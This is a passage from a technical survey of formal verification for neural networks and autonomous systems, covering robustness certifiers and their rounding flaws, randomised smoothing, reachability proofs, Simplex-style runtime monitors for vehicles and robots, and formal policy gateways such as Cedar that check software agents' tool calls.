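The check is simple enough that the program performing it can be proved correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) gives such a proof in Dafny, the language behind the cloud authorisation engine described earlier. The proof covers both the calculation of L and the comparison. Certifying one output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. Most of that time is probably overhead, because it includes reading and printing text, and the comparison needs only about 100 elementary operations for ten labels.

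An earlier certifier, which Klas Leino and colleagues published in 2021 without a proof of the code, had bugs that led it to certify outputs that were not robust. One bug made it calculate too small a value for L when a network had small weights. Tobler and colleagues rescaled the weights of an ordinary digit classifier in a way that left its true L almost unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly labelled and robust at a distance of 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. A second bug made it certify any output whose scores were all equal, at every distance, even though a tiny change can decide the label when scores are tied.

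The old certifier also estimated spectral norms with a method that approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certificate may be false. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches from above, so stopping early makes the check stricter than necessary but never unsound. For example, suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and the perpendicular direction by 4, so its spectral norm is 4. The square root of the sum of its squared entries is 5, a safe but loose bound. Multiplying the matrix by its transpose squares the two factors to 9 and 16. The same calculation on the new matrix gives 18.4, and the square root of that is 4.28. Another round gives 4.05.

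This preparation is slow because the program calculates with exact fractions. It took 17 minutes for a network that reads handwritten digits and 19 hours for one that labels the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. The check certified 95.74% of the digit images at a distance of 0.3. Attacks on the network showed that at most 97.46% could be robust, so the check missed at most 1.72% of the images. On CIFAR-10 it certified 46.12% of the images at a distance of 0.141. The network had mislabelled about a fifth of those, which is possible because a certificate shows only that a label is stable, not that it is correct.

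The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks round their calculations. The developers point out this gap.

### Rounding inside the network

Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits (about seven decimal digits in the common 32-bit format) and rounds after each operation. These small rounding errors can lead to false certificates, meaning certified inputs with a counterexample within the certified distance, even though L is usually an overestimate and so gives the check some slack. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found such certificates when testing the proved certifier and its three networks.

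How much rounding errors matter depends on who chose the weights. For the naturally trained networks, the search found false certificates only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter in practice. It found none at the standard distances of 0.141 to 0.3. When an adversary chose the weights, the search found false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard distances: 24 for the digit network (0.25% of the certified images), 204 for a network that labels pictures of clothing (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The true numbers may be higher because the search was not exhaustive. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would be unlikely to reveal the problem. A buyer who downloads a network from an untrusted supplier therefore can't rely on a certifier that ignores rounding.

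A larger L would not fix this. Rounding can move a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the rounded network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray keeps the L of the exact network and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. The new condition is

margin − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0,

where the margin is the one that the rounded network actually produced. E₁ limits the effect of rounding on the margin at x, and E₂ limits it at every input within ε of x. Both are necessary because the argument goes from the rounded margin at x to the exact one, uses L to reach the exact margin at x′, and then returns to the rounded margin there. In the earlier example, 0.9 remained after subtracting Lε. The input still passes if E₁ and E₂ add up to less than 0.9.

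The certifier calculates the allowance layer by layer. It multiplies the error from the previous layer by slightly more than the spectral norm, then adds the layer's own rounding error, which grows with the size of the numbers and the number of products the layer sums. It also confirms that no number becomes too large for the format.

Murray proved the theory in the proof checker Rocq, taking ten standard facts about spectral norms as additional assumptions. AI tools helped develop the proofs, and Murray checked the definitions and theorem statements. The certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has proved correct, although its exact-arithmetic core gives the same results as the earlier certifier on that certifier's three networks. By contrast, the 2025 certifier's code is proved, but it ignores the network's rounding.

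The new method also cuts preparation time for the CIFAR-10 network from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds by estimating the spectral norms in 64-bit floating point and keeping track of the rounding error. The table shows Murray's results for networks running in the 32-bit format. The times are for a laptop, without using a graphics processor.

| Test data | Distance | Correct | Correct and certified, ignoring rounding | Correct and certified, allowing for rounding | Time per input |
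|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% | 2.0 ms |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 3.8 ms |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 5.7 ms |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.1 | 71.9% | 62.7% | 59.1% | 4.1 ms |
| Characters, 62 labels (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 83.1% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 3.5 ms |
| Characters, 47 labels (EMNIST) | 0.3 | 83.6% | 71.3% | 68.3% | 7.7 ms |

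The HIGGS test set has 500,000 inputs, so checking all of them at this speed takes about 34 minutes. A search limited to 100 seconds per input could take more than a year on the same set.

Allowing for rounding lowers the certified share only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. There the certified share of all images, whether correctly labelled or not, falls from 46.1% to 18.9%, so a system that required a certificate would use its fallback for about four out of five images. The drop is larger because CIFAR-10 inputs are about 207 times the size of the permitted change, ε, compared with 35 times for the 62-label character network. Large inputs produce large rounding allowances, and a small ε leaves only small margins to cover them. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the character network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.2 points.

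Part of the loss comes from assuming worst-case rounding error. If the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic, it can measure much of the actual error instead. This raises the certified share on CIFAR-10 to 33.0% and the time to 14 milliseconds. Murray proposes this method for evaluating networks before deployment, but a driving planner could also use it if its cycle had 14 milliseconds to spare.

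The paper compares the method with ERAN, which uses bound propagation and is, to Murray's knowledge, the only other public verifier that accounts for rounding in networks of this size. In its own 32-bit mode, ERAN certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Even a modified version that underestimated the rounding certified only 3.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 17.5% of clothing images with correct labels. On digits it certified 96.7%, slightly more than the Lipschitz check. It took 92 to 547 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor.

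ERAN had the easier task in this comparison because it covered a smaller set of changes around each image, but all five networks had been trained for a small L, which presumably favours the Lipschitz check. ERAN's weakness is also specific to 32-bit rounding. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither tool lost any certifications to rounding, and ERAN certified more CIFAR-10 images than the Lipschitz check did. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither tool certified any inputs.

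### What the billion-parameter certificates cover

The networks in the table are tiny by current standards, but Hu and colleagues have applied Lipschitz certificates to image classifiers with one and two billion parameters. Each certificate proves local robustness around one ImageNet photograph.

The larger network correctly labelled and certified 41.2% of test images at a distance of 36/255, or about 0.14. This distance allows one colour value to change by 36 steps, or 1,296 values to change by one step each, out of about 150,000 in an image of the usual ImageNet size. At a distance of 1, the share was 22.4%, about 8 points more than the best earlier Lipschitz network. The check adds almost no time to labelling an image.

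These results don't carry over to language models of the same size. In a transformer's attention layers, the inputs affect both the values and the weights that combine them, so the output can change arbitrarily fast as the inputs grow, and attention has no Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues left attention out and mixed information between neighbouring parts of the image by shifting values between positions, which doesn't increase distances. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at distances comparable to those of other image networks. They describe a certificate for text classifiers that measures distance by the number of edits to the text, but it applies to the label a classifier assigns, not to text a model writes.

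Rounding is another obstacle. Hu and colleagues trained their networks in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three decimal digits. Murray's certifier rejects any layer that sums too many products for the format's precision. Its formula would limit bfloat16 layers to 256 inputs, and the billion-parameter networks have layers with 4,096 or more. Running the finished network in 32-bit arithmetic would avoid that limit. The certifier would still need an extension to cover this design, and someone would have to confirm that low-precision training had left every layer's norm at 1 or below.

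### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. If nearly all copies receive the same label, a small change to the input can't change the result, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs largely overlap. The method doesn't need a Lipschitz constant for the network.

If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Here p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and a fraction p of the area under the standard normal curve lies to the left of Φ⁻¹(p). If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

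The guarantee is statistical because the method estimates a lower bound on p from a sample, and a lucky sample can make that bound too high. If all the copies receive the same label and the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of error, 100 copies give a bound of 93.3%, because a lower p would produce 100 matching labels less than 0.1% of the time. With σ at 0.5, the radius is 0.75. Even when all the labels match, a radius of 1.35 requires 2,000 copies and a radius of 1.91 requires 100,000. At ten decisions per second, an error rate of 0.1% would produce a false certificate every 100 seconds on average, although the actual rate may be much lower.

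The method is hard to use at runtime mainly because it needs so many runs. Tight bounds usually require 10,000 to 100,000 runs per input, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). *RRISE* (2026) reports that an early experiment with up to 100,000 runs per ImageNet image needed more than 1,500 hours of GPU time for 50,000 images, or about 108 seconds per image. At the same speed, 2,000 runs would take roughly 2 seconds. Newer hardware would be faster, and several processors can share the runs, but a driving planner would still need a very fast network or a lot of hardware.

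Smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer or a model that the user can reach only over the internet, but the network usually needs training on noisy inputs to remain accurate. The results can be better than those of Lipschitz networks. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used 2,000 runs per ImageNet image and correctly labelled and certified 56.1% of the images at a distance of 0.14. The two-billion-parameter Lipschitz network reached 41.2% at almost the same distance, with one run per image. However, the smoothing certificate covers the majority vote, so a system that acts on a single run of the original network doesn't have that guarantee.

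Zargarbashi and colleagues also propose a check that takes less computation, with only one more run after the 50 that determine the label. It certified 56% of the images, whether or not their labels were correct, compared with 70% for full smoothing. They set its threshold on a sample of ordinary inputs so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs pass the check after an attacker has changed their label. This assumes that the future inputs, before any tampering, resemble the sample. The 5% limit applies to the inputs as a whole, so it is not a proof about any particular decision.

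## Safety checks for vehicles and robots while they move

For a machine that moves, proving that it stays in a safe set of states is more useful than certifying that its camera network is robust. For a car, the safe set could be the states from which it can still stop before an obstacle, and a robustness certificate doesn't prove that the car will stay in that set. Engineers can try to prove this in advance for the network and the machine together, or they can check each action while the machine runs and keep a safer controller ready to take over. The prototype runtime checks described below took between a few milliseconds and about 180 milliseconds on average, and they work with a network of any size. But they need a fallback that is safe from whatever state the machine is in.

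### Proving the whole loop in advance

A neural network controller and its machine form a closed loop. The network reads the machine's state and issues a command, which changes the state the network reads next. To verify the loop, a tool starts with a set of possible states and calculates the range of commands the network could issue for them. It then calculates a set that includes all the states these commands could lead to, and repeats the process for every control cycle. Each cycle starts from the previous cycle's overestimate, so the set can grow until it is too large to prove anything.

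*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), from the yearly ARCH-COMP contest, compares four tools on 12 tasks, using the same hardware throughout. The table shows how long three of the tools needed for a proof. "Time covered" is the period of motion that the proof is about.

| Task | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
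| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 1 s | no proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor (drone with four rotors) | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | no proof | no result listed | no proof |

CROWN-Reach, which extends the verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops, had to split the quadrotor's starting states into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour to cover five seconds of flight. No tool has solved the docking task, in which the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. JuliaReach proved the property only after halving the range of starting speeds. Training makes a large difference. For the robot, CORA needed 412 seconds with the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds with one trained on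 sets of states instead of single points.

Developers compute these proofs before deployment, so the proofs don't delay any decisions. But they cover little. None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons, and the cruise-control proof applies only to a car that starts at 30 to 30.2 metres per second behind a car that brakes in one particular way. If the developers retrain the network, they need a new proof.

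### The Simplex design

The Simplex architecture doesn't need these proofs because safety doesn't depend on the network. An unverified controller, such as a neural network, proposes an action, and a monitor checks it. If the check fails, a verified fallback controller takes over.

The proof uses a set of states, R, from which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The monitor approves an action only if the machine is certain to stay safe until the next check and to be in R when that check takes place. The argument is by induction:

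1. The machine starts in R.
2. If the monitor approves an action, the machine is in R again at the next check.
3. If the monitor rejects an action, the fallback takes over from a state in R and keeps the machine safe.

None of these steps depends on how the network chose the action, so developers can use a network with a trillion parameters, or replace it every week, without a new proof. A bad network will trigger the fallback more often and make the machine slow or jerky, but it can't take the machine out of R. The proof does depend on the fallback, the monitor and the model of how the machine moves.

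Suppose a car travels towards a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the fallback is to brake as hard as possible. If the brakes take 0.5 seconds to act, the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres in that time. If the brakes then slow it by 8 m/s², it needs another 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. At this speed, R therefore contains the states in which the obstacle is at least 35 metres away.

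The monitor has to allow for the distance the car covers before the next check. If it checks ten times per second and the network proposes to hold the speed, the car will be 2 metres closer at the next check, so the gap must be at least 37 metres now. If the network proposes to accelerate by 2 m/s², the car will cover 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 metres per second. It then needs 35.6 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 37.6 metres now. At 37.3 metres, the monitor would let the car hold its speed but not accelerate. Each check takes only a few multiplications, so it fits easily within a planner's time limit.

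On a wet road the brakes might slow the car by only 4 m/s². The stopping distance is then 10 + 50 = 60 metres, but a monitor set for 8 m/s² approves gaps of 37 metres. If the car starts its emergency stop 35 metres from the obstacle, it will still be travelling at about 14 m/s (51 km/h) on impact. The proof is valid, but its assumption about braking is false on this road. A monitor set for 4 m/s² would be safe on both roads, but it would make the car keep 25 metres more distance than necessary on a dry one.

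### Monitors derived from a proof

An engineer can derive the stopping-distance formula by hand, but could easily get the monitor's formula wrong for a more complicated machine. The real machine may also behave differently from the model in the proof. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) address both problems by deriving the monitor from the proof and using it to check whether the machine still fits the model.

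ModelPlex starts from a verified model in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments and the physical state changes continuously in between. It produces a formula that relates two successive states, such as a car's position and speed before and after a control cycle. The formula is true if the model permits the change from the first to the second. At runtime, a program only has to insert the measured values and evaluate the formula. As long as the result is true, the model's safety proof also applies to the real machine.

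The monitor can check both commands and physical behaviour, and a failed check has different consequences for each. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a fallback can recover if the action that caused the violation has had no permanent physical effect. For example, if a bad command has not yet reached the brakes, the system can discard it and send the fallback's command instead.

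The wet road is harder to detect in time. If the model assumes that full braking slows the car by at least 8 m/s², the car's speed must fall by at least 0.8 m/s every tenth of a second. On the wet road it falls by only 0.4 m/s, so the monitor reports that the car no longer fits the model. By then the car is already in an emergency stop and may not have enough road left. Gentle braking earlier would not have revealed the problem, because a car can slow by 2 m/s² on either surface.

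ModelPlex formulas also assume exact real numbers, which computers have to approximate. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes how another tool, VeriPhy, turns the formulas into machine code and proves that the code preserves their guarantees. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues tested the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical surroundings behave as the model assumes, which the monitors check while the robot runs.

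Some properties are difficult to monitor. A car can measure its own speed directly, but it can't check that the road ahead is clear without a perception system that turns camera images into a list of obstacles. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a monitor is valid only if this translation is correct. It also notes that generating a monitor does not by itself provide runtime assurance. In a car, for instance, something still has to act on the monitor's alarm.

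### Barrier functions

A barrier function, B, assigns a number to every state of the machine. It has to meet three conditions:

1. B is zero or more in every state in which the machine may start.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is zero or more, it falls no faster than α(B), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition limits how quickly the machine may approach the edge of the safe set. At the edge, B is 0, so α(B) is also 0 and B can't fall any further. The machine therefore never reaches a state where B is negative, which rules out every unsafe state.

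For the car, B can be the distance left over after an emergency stop. Ignoring the reaction time, this is the gap minus v²/16, where v is the speed. If α(B) is B per second, condition 3 limits the acceleration at 20 metres per second to 0.4B − 8 m/s². With a gap of 45 metres, B is 45 − 25 = 20, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 35 metres, B is 10, and the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. At 25 metres, B is 0, and it must brake at the full 8 m/s². A program can enforce this by replacing the network's command with the closest permitted one, which gives a smoother ride than a sudden switch to emergency braking.

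For machines with many state variables, nobody may know a suitable formula, so developers train a second neural network to serve as B. Because this network can be wrong, a verifier has to check that it meets the conditions. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the developers add it to the training data, retrain the network and check again. The computation needed to check every state grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a machine with six variables has 10¹² points to check, though a single journey passes close to very few of them.

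Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore verify B while the machine runs, and only for states that it could reach soon. Their monitor works as follows:

1. It calculates a region that contains every state the machine could reach within a chosen lookahead time. For this it needs a model of the machine and the limits on its commands, but it doesn't need to know how the controller works.
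2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the machine carries on.
3. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and the unsafe one for a point where B is 0.
4. It checks the barrier conditions around that point and then in neighbouring parts of the region. In each part, every ReLU neuron in B is already decided, so the check is fast.
5. If a condition fails anywhere, the monitor raises a warning, which can trigger a fallback.

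The test used a simulated satellite that approaches another one and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. An existing offline verifier took 50 seconds to prove the conditions for a network B with two layers of eight neurons, and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For eight layers of 16 neurons, it produced no result within two hours. For 16 layers of 16, it found a violation in six seconds. The runtime monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for all of these networks, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

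The monitor gave no warnings for the two networks that the offline verifier had proved correct. For the network without an offline result, it gave warnings in 5 of 323 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. A warning means only that a condition fails somewhere the satellite could go, so many of these flights might have been safe. The 4-second lookahead is useful only if the fallback can bring the satellite to safety in that time.

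The guarantee also requires every check to finish before the next observation. Because the machine keeps moving during the check, the monitor has to look two intervals further ahead than the fallback needs. With 100-millisecond intervals, a fallback that takes 5 seconds would require a lookahead of 5.2 seconds. Checks take 16 milliseconds on average, well under the interval, but Henzinger and colleagues warn that they may take longer near the edge of the safe set, where the monitor has more parts to examine. The fallback also has the least time to act there.

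*From Global to Local* (2026) describes a related design with a statistical guarantee. The design certifies a safe region in advance and uses samples to extend it near its edge while the machine runs. The learned controller acts freely inside the region. Outside it, a fallback takes over and plans with a model of the machine, starting from the learned controller's proposal. In a drone-racing example, this allowed a drone to overtake an opponent safely.

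### Online reachability

A car also has to allow for what other road users might do next. Online reachability calculates every position that each of them could reach at each moment. Suppose another car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) and can brake or accelerate by up to 8 m/s². After one second it will be between 10 and 18 metres further along the road. After three seconds it could be between 12 and 78 metres along. If the speed limit is 14 metres per second and the driver obeys it, the upper end drops to 42 metres.

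Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, proposes that a car should allow for everything other road users might do within the traffic rules. This is a compromise. A car that allowed for everything physically possible could never pass an oncoming vehicle on a two-lane road, because that vehicle might swerve into its path. But planning only for the most likely behaviour could cause a collision when someone did something else.

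Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, built a check on this idea. Each time the planner proposes a new path, the check does the following:

1. It predicts all the places that other road users could legally occupy, taking measurement errors into account.
2. It confirms that the first part of the proposed path, up to the next planning cycle, avoids all of these places.
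3. It looks for a fail-safe path that continues from there, also avoids these places, and ends with the car standing still somewhere it is allowed to stop.
4. If both steps succeed in time, the car may follow the new path. If not, it continues with the last approved path, including the fail-safe ending if necessary.

The car therefore always has an approved way to stop, even if a check fails or takes too long. Unlike in the basic Simplex design, the check produces and verifies a new fallback for each situation. It examines only the first part of the proposed path because the areas that other road users could occupy grow so quickly that a path of several seconds would often fail.

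Pek and colleagues applied the check to recordings of real traffic, with a new path every 0.6 seconds. The check took 177 milliseconds on average. They also paired it with a planner that ignored all other road users. At a junction, the check made the car brake at up to 6 m/s² and wait for less than two seconds before turning left safely.

A faster version ran in a real car. Pek and Althoff report in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* that predicting other road users took 20.1 milliseconds on average and finding a fail-safe path took 16.1, which together would fit into the 50-millisecond cycle of a planner that runs 20 times per second. In one test, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds, swerved from side to side and drove the car towards a foam dummy at about 10 metres per second. The check let the car continue until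 the last moment it could still stop, then braked to a standstill just in front of the dummy. The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments, but the other road users were either foam dummies or simulated.

*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same approach to a language model that makes driving decisions. A reachability check verifies the decisions, and the system calculates fail-safe solutions in parallel so that the car can always reach a state where it can remain safe indefinitely.

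### What the checks cost on the road

A check that accounts for every legal behaviour will sometimes reject a safe action. Pek and Althoff measured how often this happens by running the check on recordings of four drives by a human driver along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, it rejected 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.6%. They examined each rejection and judged that 47 were justified and 54 were false alarms.

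| Verdict | Reason | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Justified | Driver too close to the vehicle in front | 26 |
| Justified | Measurements of the surroundings too uncertain | 18 |
| Justified | Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 |
| False alarm | Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 |
| False alarm | Solver failed to find an existing fail-safe path | 14 |
| False alarm | Vehicle drove into a car park outside the map | 7 |

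The balance depends on how one counts the 18 uncertain situations, since the road may have been clear. A planner that kept its distance would also have avoided most of the other justified rejections. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Pek and Althoff expect that passengers would not notice this immediately, though a driver following the car might.

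Adding the missing right-of-way rules would remove a third of the rejections, but the car would then rely on other drivers to give way. Leaving a rule out is always safe, because the check then allows for more behaviours than necessary. With more rules, the car can drive less cautiously, but it has less protection when someone breaks one. The 2020 system checks for violations and stops assuming that a road user will obey a rule they have just broken. It then looks for a new fail-safe path, but by then there may not be one. In one recording, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked into the road. The car already had a fail-safe path because the researchers had relaxed the rules for this pedestrian to allow for him crossing.

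A more capable fallback also reduces the number of interventions. In another test, a simulated car cut in front of the test car and braked hard, and the test car avoided it by swerving onto the hard shoulder. Pek and Althoff calculated that swerving was still possible slightly later than braking, so a fallback that could only brake would have had to intervene sooner. But stopping is not always safe. A drone can't switch off its motors in flight, and a car that stops in the middle of a junction blocks other traffic. The 2020 system therefore lets a car enter a junction only if it has a fail-safe path that ends outside it.

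No fallback helps if the machine is already outside the set R. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can't stop in time if an obstacle first comes into view 30 metres ahead. Koschi's method therefore assumes there are undetected road users wherever the car's view is blocked. Even if a hidden obstacle is stationary, the car must then drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. With a view of 30 metres and the figures from the stopping example, its maximum speed is about 18 metres per second (66 km/h) on a dry road and 13.6 metres per second (49 km/h) on a wet one.

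## Checking a software agent's actions against formal rules

A software agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other programs, called tools. Each call has a name and a few values, such as an order for 50,000 shares, so a separate program, the gateway, can check it against a formal rule before it takes effect. The gateway does the same job as the monitor in the Simplex design, and like that monitor, it works with a model of any size.

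The gateway needs only a few microseconds per call because it checks the call's values against rules that people approved earlier, without searching for a proof. Developers can prove properties of the rules and of the program that evaluates them, but they do this before the agent starts work.

### From a written policy to a blocked order

Most companies write their policies in ordinary language. A typical system turns them into checks as follows:

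1. A language model translates the written policy into formal rules, possibly with errors.
2. People review the rules and correct them.
3. A solver searches the rules for conflicts and gaps.
4. The approved rules go to the gateway, where the agent can't change them.
5. The gateway evaluates each tool call and either forwards it or blocks it.

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a system like this for financial firms, called the Lean-Agent Protocol. One of its sample policies prohibits trades of more than 10% of the firm's available daily capital, and its sample tool call is an order for 50,000 Apple shares. If the firm has $90 million available that day and the shares cost $200 each, the limit is $9 million and the order would cost $10 million, so the gateway blocks it. The gateway would allow an order of up to 45,000 shares.

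The calculation is easy, but it needs the $200 share price, which the sample call doesn't contain. The call is a market order, which buys at whatever price sellers are asking when it arrives, so the gateway has to rely on a price feed. If the feed lags and still shows $178, the gateway calculates a cost of $8.9 million and approves an order that ends up costing $10 million. The firm could prevent this by allowing only limit orders, which set the highest price the buyer will pay. With a limit of $180, 50,000 shares can't cost more than $9 million before fees.

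The rule also has a gap if it applies to each order separately. Ten orders of $4.5 million, or 5% each, would all pass and together spend half of the day's capital. To close the gap, the rule has to add each new order to everything the agent has already committed that day and compare the total with $9 million. The gateway then approves the first two orders and blocks the third. The total must include orders that the gateway has approved but the exchange has not yet filled. Otherwise, if the agent submitted all ten within a second, the total might still be zero at each check.

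### What a solver can prove about the rules

One language for writing such rules is Cedar, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) develops as open source. A Cedar rule states who may (permit) or may not (forbid) do what to which resource, and under what conditions. The engine allows a request if at least one permit rule applies and no forbid rule does. AWS designed Cedar for human users but also uses it for its AgentCore Policy gateway for agents, according to CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). In an AWS example for this gateway, reported by VentureBeat, a customer service agent may grant refunds of up to $100 but has to pass larger claims to a human.

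Developers usually test access rules by trying individual requests, such as whether Alice can open a certain document. A solver can cover every possible request at once. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing app. Its original rule lets users view a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPG file and not private. A developer splits this into three simpler rules:

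- Owners may view their photos.
- Anyone may view PNG and JPG files.
- Nobody may view private files.

The analysis tool translates both versions into formulas and uses an SMT solver to search for a request that one version allows and the other doesn't. The solver finds one, because the new forbid rule overrides the permit rule for owners, so they can no longer view their own private photos. The developer then removes the forbid rule and adds "unless the file is private" to the rule about PNG and JPG files. The solver now determines that no such request exists, which proves that the two versions make the same decision for every user and every photo.

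The same tool can find mistakes within a single set of rules. It reports permit rules whose conditions contradict each other, permit rules that another rule makes redundant, and permit rules that a forbid rule cancels completely. For example, if the trading firm had one rule that permits orders above $10 million with a manager's approval and another that forbids all orders above $9 million, the first rule would never have any effect. The solver can report this conflict, but the firm has to decide which rule it wants.

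The translation into formulas has to avoid false alarms. Suppose a rule applies only if team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Teams can't contain each other in a circle, so the rule never applies. But unless the formulas exclude circles, the solver will report one as a counterexample. *Cedar* (2024) describes excluding circles only among the teams a rule can refer to, which is enough because any rule can refer to only a finite number of them. A formula stating that no team ever contains itself would cover all possible teams and make the problem undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case, and the solver may run out of time.

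This makes the analysis sound and complete, which AWS has proved in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. According to the slide deck *Lean*, the proofs don't cover the program that writes the formulas in the solver's input format, or the solver itself, which could have soundness defects like those Philipp found.

### What happens on each call

Once the rules are in place, deciding on a request is quick. *Cedar* reports decision times for three sample apps. For a document-sharing app, the median was 4 microseconds with five each of users, groups, documents and folders, and 5 microseconds with 50 of each. For an app that hosts code, it was about 11 microseconds. At least 99% of decisions took less than 10 microseconds in the document app and less than 20 in the code app. Rego, another language for access rules, took a median of 76 to 676 microseconds in the document app. In the third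 app, which manages task lists, Cedar was on average about 43 times as fast as Rego. These times don't include loading rules and data from storage, which could easily take longer than the decision. Even so, the delay would be small for an agent whose actions take 100 milliseconds or more.

A wrong decision could still come from a bug in the engine. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain how AWS tries to prevent this. The team wrote the engine's logic twice, once as a short, readable model in Lean and once as fast production code in the language Rust. The model has 1,673 lines and the production code 15,693. The team then proved several properties of the model, which hold for every request and every set of rules:

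- If a forbid rule applies, the engine denies the request.
- If no permit rule applies, the engine denies the request.
- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- The engine can skip rules that its index marks as irrelevant without changing the decision.
- The engine always reaches a decision.

Cedar's engine ignores any rule that causes an error, for instance by referring to a field that doesn't exist. This is cautious for a permit rule, but ignoring a forbid rule could let through a request that the rule should block. Cedar therefore includes a validator, which checks rules in advance against a list of the fields that requests and resources may contain. Another proof shows that a rule the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as a reference to a missing field, as long as the requests match the list.

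These proofs apply to the Lean model, but customers use the Rust code. To check whether the two agree, AWS sends both millions of random inputs and compares the answers. It runs these tests daily for six hours per property. Disselkoen and colleagues found four bugs while working on the proofs and another 21 through random testing, including one in an external package for reading internet addresses. The tests could still miss a rare difference. The developers of the cloud authorisation engine described earlier went further and wrote the engine itself in a language with built-in verification.

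For an agent that trades shares under Cedar rules, the evidence for a decision would therefore come from several places.

| Claim | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|
| A forbid rule always overrides a permit rule | Proof about the Lean model | Before each release of Cedar |
| The production code gives the same answers as the model | Random tests | Daily |
| A rewritten set of rules allows the same orders as the old one | Solver | Before the new rules take effect |
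| This order is within the limit | Evaluation of the rules | On every call |
| The price in the calculation is correct | Trust in the price feed | On every call |

### The claim of a proof in five microseconds

Rashie proposes proving every action separately. The Lean-Agent Protocol turns each tool call into a mathematical statement, such as "this order complies with the capital limit", and lets the call through only if Lean's kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, confirms a proof of the statement. The paper reports that this takes about 5 microseconds per call and recommends the protocol for high-frequency trading.

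AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, an article about Cedar, reports that Cedar's Lean model takes an average of five microseconds to process one input during random testing. The model runs as an ordinary program and answers "allow" or "deny" without constructing or checking a new proof. Checking all of Cedar's proofs and compiling the models takes 185 seconds, but the developers do this in advance, not for each request. Disselkoen and colleagues report similar figures, with a median of 6 microseconds for the model, 10 microseconds for the Rust code, and about three minutes for checking the proofs and compiling.

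Rashie doesn't report timings of the protocol itself. It might be fast for simple rules, because proving that one known number is smaller than another takes little more than comparing them. But the system would also have to write the statement in Lean and produce a proof for the kernel to check. Even if all this took only 5 microseconds, it would be too slow for the fastest trading firms, which take about 2.8 microseconds in total to respond to market data.

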